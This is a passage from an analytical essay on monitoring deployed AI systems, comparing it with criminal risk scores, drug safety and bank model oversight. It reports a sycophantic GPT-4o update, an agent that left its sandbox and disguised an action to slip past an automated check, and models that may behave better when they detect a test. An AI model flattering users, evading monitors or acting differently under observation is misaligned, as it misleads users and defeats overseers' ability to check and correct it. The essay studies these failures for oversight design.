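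Performance changed less on other tasks. *ChatLog* (2023) put questions from 21 benchmarks (standard test sets) to ChatGPT every month, and some every day. Chen and colleagues report that most of the changes it found on common benchmarks were below 5%. James Zou, one of those colleagues, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was improving or declining. The June version was also better at resisting a well-known trick for obtaining forbidden answers, complying 31% of the time instead of 78%. Because one update can change mathematics, formatting and refusals at once, a single number cannot summarise its effect.

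### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI fine-tunes its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal and made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

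OpenAI had tested the update in four ways before launch.

| Test | What OpenAI checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed question sets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Passed |
| A/B test | Reactions of a small group of users who received the new version | Favourable |
| Expert testing | Staff impressions from long conversations | Some testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off |

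None of these tests measured sycophancy. The numbers were favourable, and OpenAI launched the model despite the doubts of a few experienced people. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff then watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had its finding within days, whereas a court that evaluates a risk score on people released in a single year may wait four years for one.

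The A/B test was a weak check because it shared a proxy label with the training. Clicks had become part of the reward and were also among the test's measures of success. An update that trains a model to please users will tend to do well when users are asked whether they are pleased, just as an instrument trained on arrests will tend to look accurate when a researcher validates it on arrests. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback.

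The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI wrote that users had begun to seek deeply personal advice from it, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This made the same flaw more dangerous, because flattery does little harm to someone who wants a recipe but may do a lot to someone deciding whether to stop seeing a doctor.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It has also committed to letting qualitative evidence of behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. This rule leaves the threshold to judgment, unlike the control limits a hospital would set for a predictive model. The testers' concerns were the only warning before launch, but OpenAI does not report how often such concerns turn out to be unfounded.

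### Faults around an unchanged model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that serves Claude, which made its answers worse in August and early September 2025.

On 5 August a routing error began sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how traffic was balanced raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Another fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply in English might contain a Thai word. A third appeared when engineers, trying to fix how the software chose tokens, removed an old workaround that they thought was unnecessary. This exposed a bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token.

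Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its own tests had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

An average score was of so little use partly because a small amount of misrouting barely changes it. Suppose that a healthy system answers 80% of test questions correctly and a misrouted request succeeds 60% of the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average falls by only 0.16 percentage points. By the formula that gave the number of defendants a county needs, an 80% chance of detecting that fall would require about 980,000 questions in each period. With 16% misrouted, the average falls by 3.2 points and about 2,600 questions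 are enough. These figures also assume that the test questions go through the same servers as the public's, since a test on a correctly configured server would miss the fault at any sample size.

The harm was also uneven because once the software had sent a person's request to the wrong server, it tended to send that person's follow-up requests there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many while others saw no change. Counting affected users would have shown a much larger problem than counting affected requests. Looking for a specific symptom can also take much less work than measuring average quality. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters in replies and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

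Users of Claude Code complained again in the spring of 2026. This time the causes were three changes to the product around the model. The model's weights did not change, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). On 4 March, The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users faced extreme delays. Another problem involved the caching of stored data. On 16 April the company added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to be less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, this made its code worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

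The changes reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that at first neither its staff's use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems. Users had again complained before the tests gave any warning, less than six months after Anthropic announced more sensitive tests. The April change to the system prompt shows that a small edit can alter a general-purpose system. One added instruction lowered quality in a task it did not mention, an effect that a reviewer reading the instruction could easily miss.

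### What practitioners told NIST

Judging by the research behind NIST's report on monitoring, the difficulties that OpenAI and Anthropic describe are common. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal officials, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. (They report more than 250 participants in total, although these figures add up to 216.) They also expanded an initial set of 23 papers to 87 by following citations and taking suggestions from participants. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and passages from the papers by theme.

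The method produces a list of problems that informed people consider serious. It cannot show how common each problem is, because participants were invited or came out of interest, and the organisers worked from notes, not recordings. The literature search stopped in June 2025, before either of Anthropic's accounts appeared.

Participants complained of a lack of reference answers, which researchers call ground truth. According to one of the papers, labels after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable. A parole board that waits three years will learn whether a man was arrested, but nobody may ever record whether a chatbot's summary of a contract left out an important clause. A lawyer would have to read both to find out.

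Without reference answers, drift is hard to define as well as detect. Participants asked how to tell whether a model has become stale, and some wanted agreed baselines with thresholds that would trigger a review. One asked how drift measurement is affected when monitoring quickly leads to intervention. Courts face the same question when a risk score prompts supervision that changes the outcomes used to check the score.

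Users form another feedback loop, which participants thought researchers had neglected. Users may learn to phrase requests in ways that work, or stop asking for what the system does badly. Either habit would reduce recorded failures without the model improving. Users may also come to trust the answers more and check them less, so that errors continue while complaints stop. A monitor who sees only the conversations cannot easily distinguish these cases from real progress.

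Participants also described weak incentives to monitor. Companies face pressure to release quickly, customers may not pay for monitoring, and disclosing an incident hurts the firm that does it while benefiting everyone else. A model's developer may not know how other companies use it unless they share that information, which privacy law and contracts can prevent. One participant said that an organisation could take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from full ethical review. By then the provider may have replaced the version the study was meant to examine.

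### Signals in place of an outcome

When reference answers are missing, providers use several kinds of evidence instead. Each substitutes for the arrest or missed hearing that a risk instrument predicts.

| Signal | What stands in for the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Few people rate, and some like bad answers |
| Aggregated usage analysis | Nothing, since it counts topics and tasks | Quality can fall while the tasks stay the same |
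| Models as judges | Another model's verdict | False alarms can outnumber rare failures |
| Incident reports | A complaint or a news story | No record of how many interactions went well |
| Review of action sequences | A verdict on a whole task | Stopping the task hides how it would have ended |

#### User ratings

User ratings are labels, but users choose which answers to rate. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people will ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, and that users rate one in five bad answers and one in fifty good ones. The provider then collects 20 negative ratings and 18 positive ones, so 53% of ratings are negative although only 10% of answers were bad. If a new button doubles the share of satisfied users who respond, the negative share falls to 36% with no change in the answers.

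A provider can track changes in ratings instead of their level, but this works only while raters' habits stay the same. Ratings also miss errors that users cannot see. Someone who asks a medical question because they don't know the answer may give a confident but wrong answer a thumbs-up. The GPT-4o update shows that the more a company trains on ratings, the less independent evidence they provide.

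#### Aggregated usage analysis

Tools such as Anthropic's Clio summarise patterns across many conversations so that analysts can study use without exposing individual users. They can reveal a change in the mix of tasks, written P(X) in the notation of dataset shift. For example, if personal advice rises from 5% to 15% of conversations, and the system fails in 4% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall failure rate rises from 1.15% to 1.45%. An analyst could calculate this before anyone reviewed a new conversation, as long as the failure rate within each kind of task has not changed.

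Usage analysis does not detect changes in that rate. If people had asked the same questions before and after the GPT-4o update, topic counts would have stayed the same while the answers got worse. Clio's developers, quoted by Rao and colleagues, say that the tool cannot establish what a user intended and that its findings may not hold for other systems. Broad categories protect individuals' privacy but can merge a few dangerous requests with many harmless ones.

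#### Models as judges

A provider with millions of conversations cannot have people read them all, so it may use a language model as a judge and treat its grades as labels. Suppose 100 of 100,000 interactions are serious failures, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. It flags 90 real failures and 999 acceptable answers, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. Most flags are wrong because failures are rare, as with bail scores that flag people for rare violent crimes. The judge is 90 times as likely to flag a failure as an acceptable answer, but that ratio would have to be about 1,000 for half its flags to be correct.

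A monitor who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total by subtracting the rate of false flags from the observed rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

(1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's assumed error rate. If the judge flags 1.1% of acceptable answers instead of 1%, the same calculation gives a rate slightly below zero. A provider that switches to a newer judge can therefore record a sudden improvement or decline in a system that has not changed. The provider should keep a set of conversations graded by people and test every new judge on it first. If the judge and the system had similar training, they may also make similar mistakes, in which case the judge would approve the errors that matter most.

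#### Incident reports

Reports from users, journalists and staff can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, and such reports led to both of Anthropic's investigations. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first serving fault began, Anthropic announced in its public log of the faults, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. The log gave affected customers dates to compare with their own records.

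Incident reports record failures but not the total number of uses, so they can't give a failure rate. If complaints double in a month, the system may have gotten worse, more people may be using it, or a news story may have prompted people to write in. Workshop participants said that existing incident records depend heavily on press coverage. Each public database uses its own criteria, so their counts are not comparable. A small harm spread over thousands of people, such as slightly worse advice, may never be reported.

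#### Review of action sequences

An *agent* is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs and changing files. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods and released to some of its staff. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also led it to look for ways around restrictions. It once left the closed environment it was supposed to work in, and another time it disguised an action so that an automated check would not block it. Tests before deployment had not captured these behaviours, and OpenAI paused access.

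Earlier safeguards had judged each action separately, but a series of acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The company also turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions over long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity.

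The label here is a judgment that a sequence of actions was heading somewhere the user would not have wanted, and it can mislead in several ways. OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying these failures, so the replay shows little about new kinds of failure. Chance affects each replay, and the model may not repeat what it did before. Pausing a session also creates selective labels, because nobody learns whether the model would have gone on to do harm. OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor's cautious first version to interrupt people less, so alarms could fall because the model behaves better or because the monitor flags less.

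### How many clean interactions prove a failure rare

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This is more reassuring if there were many sessions, but the company did not give the number.

If a system fails at a true rate p and interactions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n interactions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

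(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The last column below applies the bound to a hypothetical service that handles 10 million interactions a day.

| Interactions judged, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still consistent with the result |
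|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The bound also depends on several conditions that are hard to meet in practice.

If reviewers judge every interaction correctly, finding no failures in 3,000 interactions supports an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. If they miss half of all failures, the bound rises to 0.2%. The interactions must also be a random sample of real use, because results on a set of test questions limit the failure rate only for similar questions. Finally, the interactions must be independent. If the 3,000 interactions come from 100 long sessions and a fault usually spoils a whole session, the evidence is closer to 100 cases and the bound to 3%.

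The system must also stay the same during the test. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. A provider that wanted to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would need 300,000 interactions without a failure for each version. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of human review every ten weeks. Pooling versions would reduce the work but would assume that no update had changed the failure rate, which is what monitoring is supposed to check.

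Detecting a change in a rare event is just as demanding. A provider needs about 235,000 interactions in each period to detect that the failure rate has doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, according to the formula used for the county's missed hearings.

Reviewers can save effort by combining a judge model with a random sample. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 1,089 of 100,000 interactions. Suppose reviewers check all of those and confirm 90 failures, then check a random 3,000 of the remaining 98,911 and find none. The 3/n bound allows up to about 99 failures among the unflagged interactions, so the total is between 90 and about 189. Without the random sample, reviewers could not bound the number of failures the judge missed. The sample serves the same purpose as a court's lottery for releasing defendants, but collecting it puts nobody at risk.

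### Behaviour under test

A parole score gives the same total whether a researcher or a parole examiner adds up the points, but language models may be less consistent. Rao and colleagues cite work in which models detected that someone was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that models behave better when they appear to be under observation than in ordinary use. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the findings, lists methods for detecting deceptive behaviour among the areas that researchers have not explored enough.

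An AI system that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it, but the possibility that it does weakens any bound on its failure rate calculated from test results. If 3,000 test interactions produce no failures, the failure rate under test conditions is probably below 0.1%, but the rate in real use could be higher by an unknown amount. More test questions would not narrow that gap, because it does not come from chance.

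To check whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use, a provider can take tasks from real use, remove personal details and give them to the model as tests. It can then compare the failure rate with the one reviewers find in live conversations. A difference would need careful interpretation, since the tests may also lack the long histories and connected tools of real sessions. The comparison requires access to live conversations, which privacy rules restrict for good reason, as Anthropic's engineers found when they tried to trace the faults of 2025.

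## Testing the argument from precedent

Several authors already treat criminal risk instruments as a lesson for AI. Ludwig and Mullainathan's *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) argues that the justice system's experience with algorithms applies equally to the labour market, education, credit and health care. The Center for Justice Innovation's *As AI Shapes the Future, Courts Can Learn from the Past* (2026) presents risk assessments as a cautionary tale for courts that adopt AI. Both focus mainly on poor design and racial bias. Sampson, who does study drift, warned in Vital City that AI tools are accelerating predictive risk assessment, but he did not extend the lesson to chatbots or agents. None of these sources makes the full argument from old risk scores to monitoring AI systems, so the version below is a reconstruction.

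1. Risk instruments that agencies used without scheduled checks lost accuracy, and nobody noticed.
2. The causes were general. Society changed, officials' decisions filtered the outcomes, and nobody had the job of checking.
3. AI systems in use are subject to the same causes.
4. Therefore AI systems need checks on fixed dates, outcome data that the system has not influenced, a named owner, and a rule for withdrawal.

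A difference between a chatbot and a paper score matters to this argument only if it removes one of the causes or stops one of the remedies from working. Three of the remedies each address one cause. Fixed dates address a changing world, uninfluenced outcomes address the filtering, and an owner addresses the lack of anyone responsible. The withdrawal rule addresses none of these causes. It is based on the observation that the federal prison system reviewed its score but had no rule for acting on the findings.

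### Did accuracy fall unnoticed?

The opening claim is that nobody scheduled a check, accuracy fell, and years passed before anyone knew. Hardly any documented case has all three features. Researchers found the errors in the 1938 Illinois table by testing it on people paroled in its first two years. No court ever used the Chicago models that overpredicted arrest.

New York City's 2003 bail instrument is the closest precedent. Ludwig and Mullainathan, whose colleagues helped build its replacement, report that the old tool showed signs of miscalibration by race. They do not say whether this was already true in 2003, so the tool may have been miscalibrated from the start. It recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new tool, which they say the city introduced in November 2019, recommended release for 83.9% and 83.5%, respectively. City officials had set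 the new cut-offs by estimating how far releases could rise without more missed court dates. Because the city changed both the weights and the cut-offs, the comparison does not show how much of the old tool's strictness was due to its age.

Other instruments held up, including the federal parole score over six years in the 1970s. The failures may also be unrepresentative, because researchers have more reason to publish on an instrument that went wrong, and the Chicago study covers an exceptional fall in arrests. But selection can also hide failures, because researchers cannot study drift at an agency that keeps no outcome records. The published cases therefore don't show what share of unchecked instruments decayed.

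The argument needs only the weaker claim that officials who use a score every day cannot tell whether it is still accurate. For example, in Sampson's *Marked by Time*, people with low self-control were more likely to be arrested in both Chicago cohorts, so the factor appeared to keep working. But at age 20, people with low self-control born in the 1990s had the same arrest rate as people with high self-control born in the 1980s.

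Suppose 20 counties leave their risk scores unchecked for ten years, and 15 scores stay accurate while five come to overpredict by half. In those five counties, a forecast of 30% now means an actual risk of 20%. The stable scores reduce the average benefit of a check, but the counties have to check all 20 to find the five that drifted.

### Were the causes general?

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue instead that algorithms in criminal justice failed because people built them badly. For example, a developer may build a sentencing tool that predicts only reoffending, although judges also weigh remorse and culpability. If bad construction were the whole explanation, later checks would add little to a thorough test before launch.

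Their account still supports much of the argument. Selective labels are one of the construction problems they describe, and they say that weak tools persist because buyers cannot judge them and no regulator stops them. This is close to saying that nobody had the job of checking. Poor construction also does not explain the failure of models that were sound at launch, such as the kidney injury models in veterans' hospitals. An agency needs both good construction and later checks because they deal with different errors.

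A second objection is that the lapses came from the way American criminal justice is organised. In *AI in Criminal Justice*, Wroblewski (2026) describes thousands of under-resourced police departments, prosecutors' offices, courts and probation units that lack the expertise to evaluate the tools vendors sell them. He proposes a shared body to test tools, publish assessments and coordinate incident reporting. A large AI developer, by contrast, already employs specialists, records how people use its system, and can restore an earlier version within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

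Central control helps, but it did not prevent drift in Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu levels from people's searches. Google had the data and the staff, and it controlled the search algorithm. Montana and colleagues cite the service as a parallel to their own findings because changes to that algorithm led it to overpredict flu severely.

Developers' records are also less complete than the objection assumes. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, examined providers' documentation from May 2026. By default, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. Google kept equivalent logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. These periods are suitable for detecting misuse but too short for studying outcomes that take months to appear. If a company uses a model to draft a contract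 in January and a dispute over a missing clause begins in June, the provider's log from January may no longer exist.

The organisation that learns the outcome often does not have the logs. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for tracking drift and the organisations that adopt a product responsible for the safety of clinical work, and warns that separate data stores may limit monitoring across them. Public agencies may also be unaware that their staff are using a model. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a framework for agencies that use AI, notes that staff often take up chatbots without a contract or oversight from their IT department. If a county court does not know that a clerk used a model, it cannot tell the developer that the model misstated a defendant's record.

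### Five differences between AI systems and risk scores

The causes of drift seem general enough to affect AI systems, and *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) treats distribution shift as a problem for most applications of predictive systems. But general-purpose systems differ from risk scores in at least five ways that could defeat the argument.

| Difference | What it makes easier | What it makes harder |
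|---|---|---|
| Developers change the model | Dating, testing and reversing a change | Keeping up with frequent changes |
| No agreed outcome exists | Nothing | Measuring accuracy at all |
| Versions last months | Removing a faulty version | Studying slow effects |
| Users and models adapt to checks | Nothing | Trusting a good result |
| An update reaches everyone at once | Collecting cases and distributing a repair | Limiting the harm from a fault |

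#### The developer changes the model

A developer can send the same thousand requests to the old and new versions of a model and compare the answers, whereas a court cannot observe how its 2003 defendants would have behaved under different conditions. Changes that a company makes to its own model are therefore easier to study than changes in society, but deployed AI systems are subject to both.

Frequent updates make fixed reassessment dates inadequate. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends a full reassessment of higher-risk tools every year and immediately after any major update. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, so a court that used it for case work could face six full reassessments that year. Few counties could afford that. A court could instead require in its contract that the provider announce changes and keep one version available for a year, though it would miss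 improvements.

#### No agreed outcome exists

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. This difference damages the argument from precedent most, because nobody can collect outcome data free of a system's influence without knowing what outcome to measure.

Like the users of AI systems, courts never had an agreed outcome to measure risk instruments against, since arrest only stands in for crime. AI systems can still be monitored if an outcome is defined for each use. If clerks use a chatbot to summarise case files, the court can draw 200 summaries at random and count the wrong dates, charges and convictions. The reviewer should list the facts in the file before reading the summary, so that the chatbot does not influence the standard used to judge it.

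The result would be weak evidence of how well the same chatbot drafts a supervision plan. The argument therefore supports checks on particular uses much more than a single revalidation of the whole system. The organisation that uses the model often has to be responsible for these checks, since the developer does not know every use.

#### Versions last months

Revalidating a parole score can take four years, most of it spent collecting a cohort and waiting for arrests. A developer would have retired the version of a chatbot under study by then, but checking a chatbot can take much less time. A service with 10 million interactions a day can draw a random sample of 3,000 within minutes. If the relevant outcome appears within 30 days and reviewers need two weeks, the results would be ready in about six weeks, while a version that lasts ten weeks is still in use.

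The precedent does not work for slow harms. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which is concerned with effects on children's development, considers the monitoring of drugs after approval the closest analogue. A three-year study of children would cover about 15 versions of a model replaced every ten weeks. By comparing children who had access with similar children who did not, researchers could learn whether the product had done harm, but probably not which version had caused it.

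#### Users and models adapt to checks

Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, which a bail instrument cannot do during a revalidation study. Chatbot users also learn to avoid requests that fail, whereas defendants cannot change their age or past convictions to improve a bail score. A developer that knows an evaluator will ask the same 500 questions every January can also train the model to do well on those questions without improving it elsewhere.

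Checks on AI systems should still have fixed dates, so that a skipped check is obvious, but the evaluator should draw new cases from live use each time and withhold them from the developer until the check is over. The evaluator's independence also matters more for AI systems than it did for a parole table. *The Watchtower Imperative* compares outside evaluation of AI with financial auditing, which the law requires because companies reporting on themselves have incentives that conflict with investors' need for accurate information.

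#### An update reaches everyone at once

A mistake in one county's score harms defendants in that county, while a faulty chatbot update can reach millions of people the same day. If a service handles 10 million interactions a day and an update raises the rate of serious failures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, serious failures rise from 100 a day to 1,000.

At this scale, the developer can limit the harm by first giving the update to 1% of traffic, or 100,000 interactions a day. That group would have about 1 failure a day under the old rate and about 10 under the new one. An alarm set at five failures a day would go off falsely on about 0.4% of days and would detect the fault on the first day about 97% of the time. The developer could then withdraw the update after about 10 failures instead of 1,000.

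Scale makes monitoring easier only when there is a usable outcome to count, and the calculation holds only if someone recognises every failure. If monitors notice only one in five, they would expect to see 2 failures in the group instead of 10, and the alarm would catch the fault on the first day only about 5% of the time.

None of these differences removes a cause of drift. Developers can compare versions and return to earlier ones, which makes some checks easier than any available to a court, but adaptation to the checks and the lack of an agreed outcome make the results less trustworthy.

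### Drug safety and bank models as precedents

Drug safety and banking both have established systems for monitoring products or models in use. If either is a better precedent for AI, the criminal justice record may add little.

Drug regulators continue to monitor medicines after approval because trials are too small to find every harm. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement?*, Peter Embi, who coined the term "algorithmovigilance" for the equivalent monitoring of algorithms, says that even trials with thousands of people miss some adverse events. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular reaction, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 under the 3/n bound, or 1,000 cases among a million patients. Tests of an AI system before release leave the same kind of gap. *Algorithmovigilance, Lessons From Pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi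 and colleagues, 2024) discusses which drug safety methods could help monitor AI in health care.

A drug has two advantages that an AI system lacks. It stays chemically the same after approval, and randomised trials show what happens to similar patients who do not take it. Ludwig and Mullainathan wrote in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration required trials for drugs, but that there was no similar requirement for algorithms. Drug companies also have a legal duty to monitor their drugs, whereas *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the main databases of AI incidents as voluntary and poorly connected with each other.

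Bank lending is a closer match to criminal justice because banks also score people to predict a later event and never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. American supervisors issued guidance on managing such models in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, recommends many of the practices that the argument supports. It advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and to consider recalibrating the model when errors persistently exceed the limits the bank has set. It also advises them to name the people responsible at each stage and to arrange "effective challenge", meaning review by experts who are independent and senior enough to force a change.

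But the guidance sets no frequency for checks and no enforceable standard, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what they rescinded, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, the bank models most like a bail score.

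The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies intended to request information about such models, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned in July. The supervisors with the longest experience of model monitoring had therefore not yet decided how to apply it to general-purpose systems.

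| Point of comparison | Criminal risk instruments | Approved drugs | Bank models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change during use | Only when officials revise them | None | When the bank adjusts them |
| Usual outcome | New arrest or missed hearing | Illness or death | Loss, such as an unpaid loan |
| Checks | Yearly in federal prisons, otherwise irregular | Continuous | As often as the bank decides |
| Outcomes free of influence | Rare | Untreated patients in trials | None for refused applicants |
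| Owner | Often nobody | Manufacturer and regulator | Staff named by the bank |
| Withdrawal | Usually no rule | Regulator can withdraw approval | Bank applies its own limits |

Drug safety is the better precedent for finding rare harms and for giving an outside body the power to act, and bank guidance is better for assigning work within an organisation. But bank guidance defines model risk as financial harm from relying on models. When a lender wrongly refuses a thousand creditworthy people, it loses some profit, while the people refused may lose a home or a business. A court bears even less of the harm when a score overpredicts. The criminal justice record therefore adds long experience, which the other two lack, of models whose errors fall mainly on people with no power over them.

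### The objection that monitoring legitimises bad tools

Some critics would reject the conclusion because they think certain tools should not be used at all. Stevenson and Cox trace risk assessment to eugenic ideas about crime. Koepke and Robinson report growing doubt that pretrial instruments serve the goals of bail reform. Ludwig and Mullainathan quote Harcourt's prediction that risk tools will "unquestionably aggravate the already intolerable racial imbalance in our prison populations".

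Their criticisms suggest an objection to monitoring itself. A regular check tests whether a score still predicts arrests, so a tool that passes can seem acceptable even if its use is unjust. A perfectly calibrated forecast of arrest can still reproduce unequal policing. Official statements can also make a check sound more reassuring than it is, as the government's account of the federal prisons' PATTERN reviews did in the 2025 Maryland case.

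The Council on Criminal Justice responds by asking whether a tool is permissible before asking how to monitor it. Its screen covers, among other things, systems that decide on detention without substantial human review, impair a person's right to contest a decision, or get around constitutional protections. An agency that cannot remove such a problem should not use the system, and agencies should generally avoid higher-risk tools with little expected benefit. But this screen would probably not satisfy someone who opposes risk scores in principle, because a score that only advises a judge could pass it.

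Defenders of the tools reply that the alternative is human judgment, which has its own biases. Sampson says he is not calling for an end to predictive tools. The Center for Justice Innovation takes a similar view, based on its 2019 study of more than 175,000 New York City defendants. The study found that scores could reinforce racial disparities even when they appeared free of bias, but that more targeted use could reduce both incarceration and disparities. The Center therefore advises agencies to decide what they want a score to achieve before adopting it. Judges can still undo such a design. New York's new tool recommended release at nearly equal rates for Black and white defendants, but the judges' decisions produced a gap of 3 percentage points in favour of white defendants.

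Monitoring has also given critics some of their best evidence. The federal reviews measured the racial gaps in PATTERN, and a comparison of forecasts with outcomes revealed the errors in Denver. An agency that stopped checking would still have the tool but would know less about its harms. The objection is strongest where no result could lead to withdrawal, because monitoring then serves only to certify the tool. This is a better reason for a withdrawal rule than any of the three causes provides, and the rule should cover unjust effects as well as lost accuracy.

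AI systems are often technically simple to withdraw. *Beyond Training* found that two of the three providers it examined most closely offer a way to suspend or revoke a running system. General-purpose tools pose a harder problem, because staff may use them without anyone having decided to adopt them. When a probation officer pastes a case file into a public chatbot, no purchase triggers a review and no official considers whether the use is acceptable. The Council recommends that agencies write a policy for such uses, which would at least give someone the authority to forbid them.
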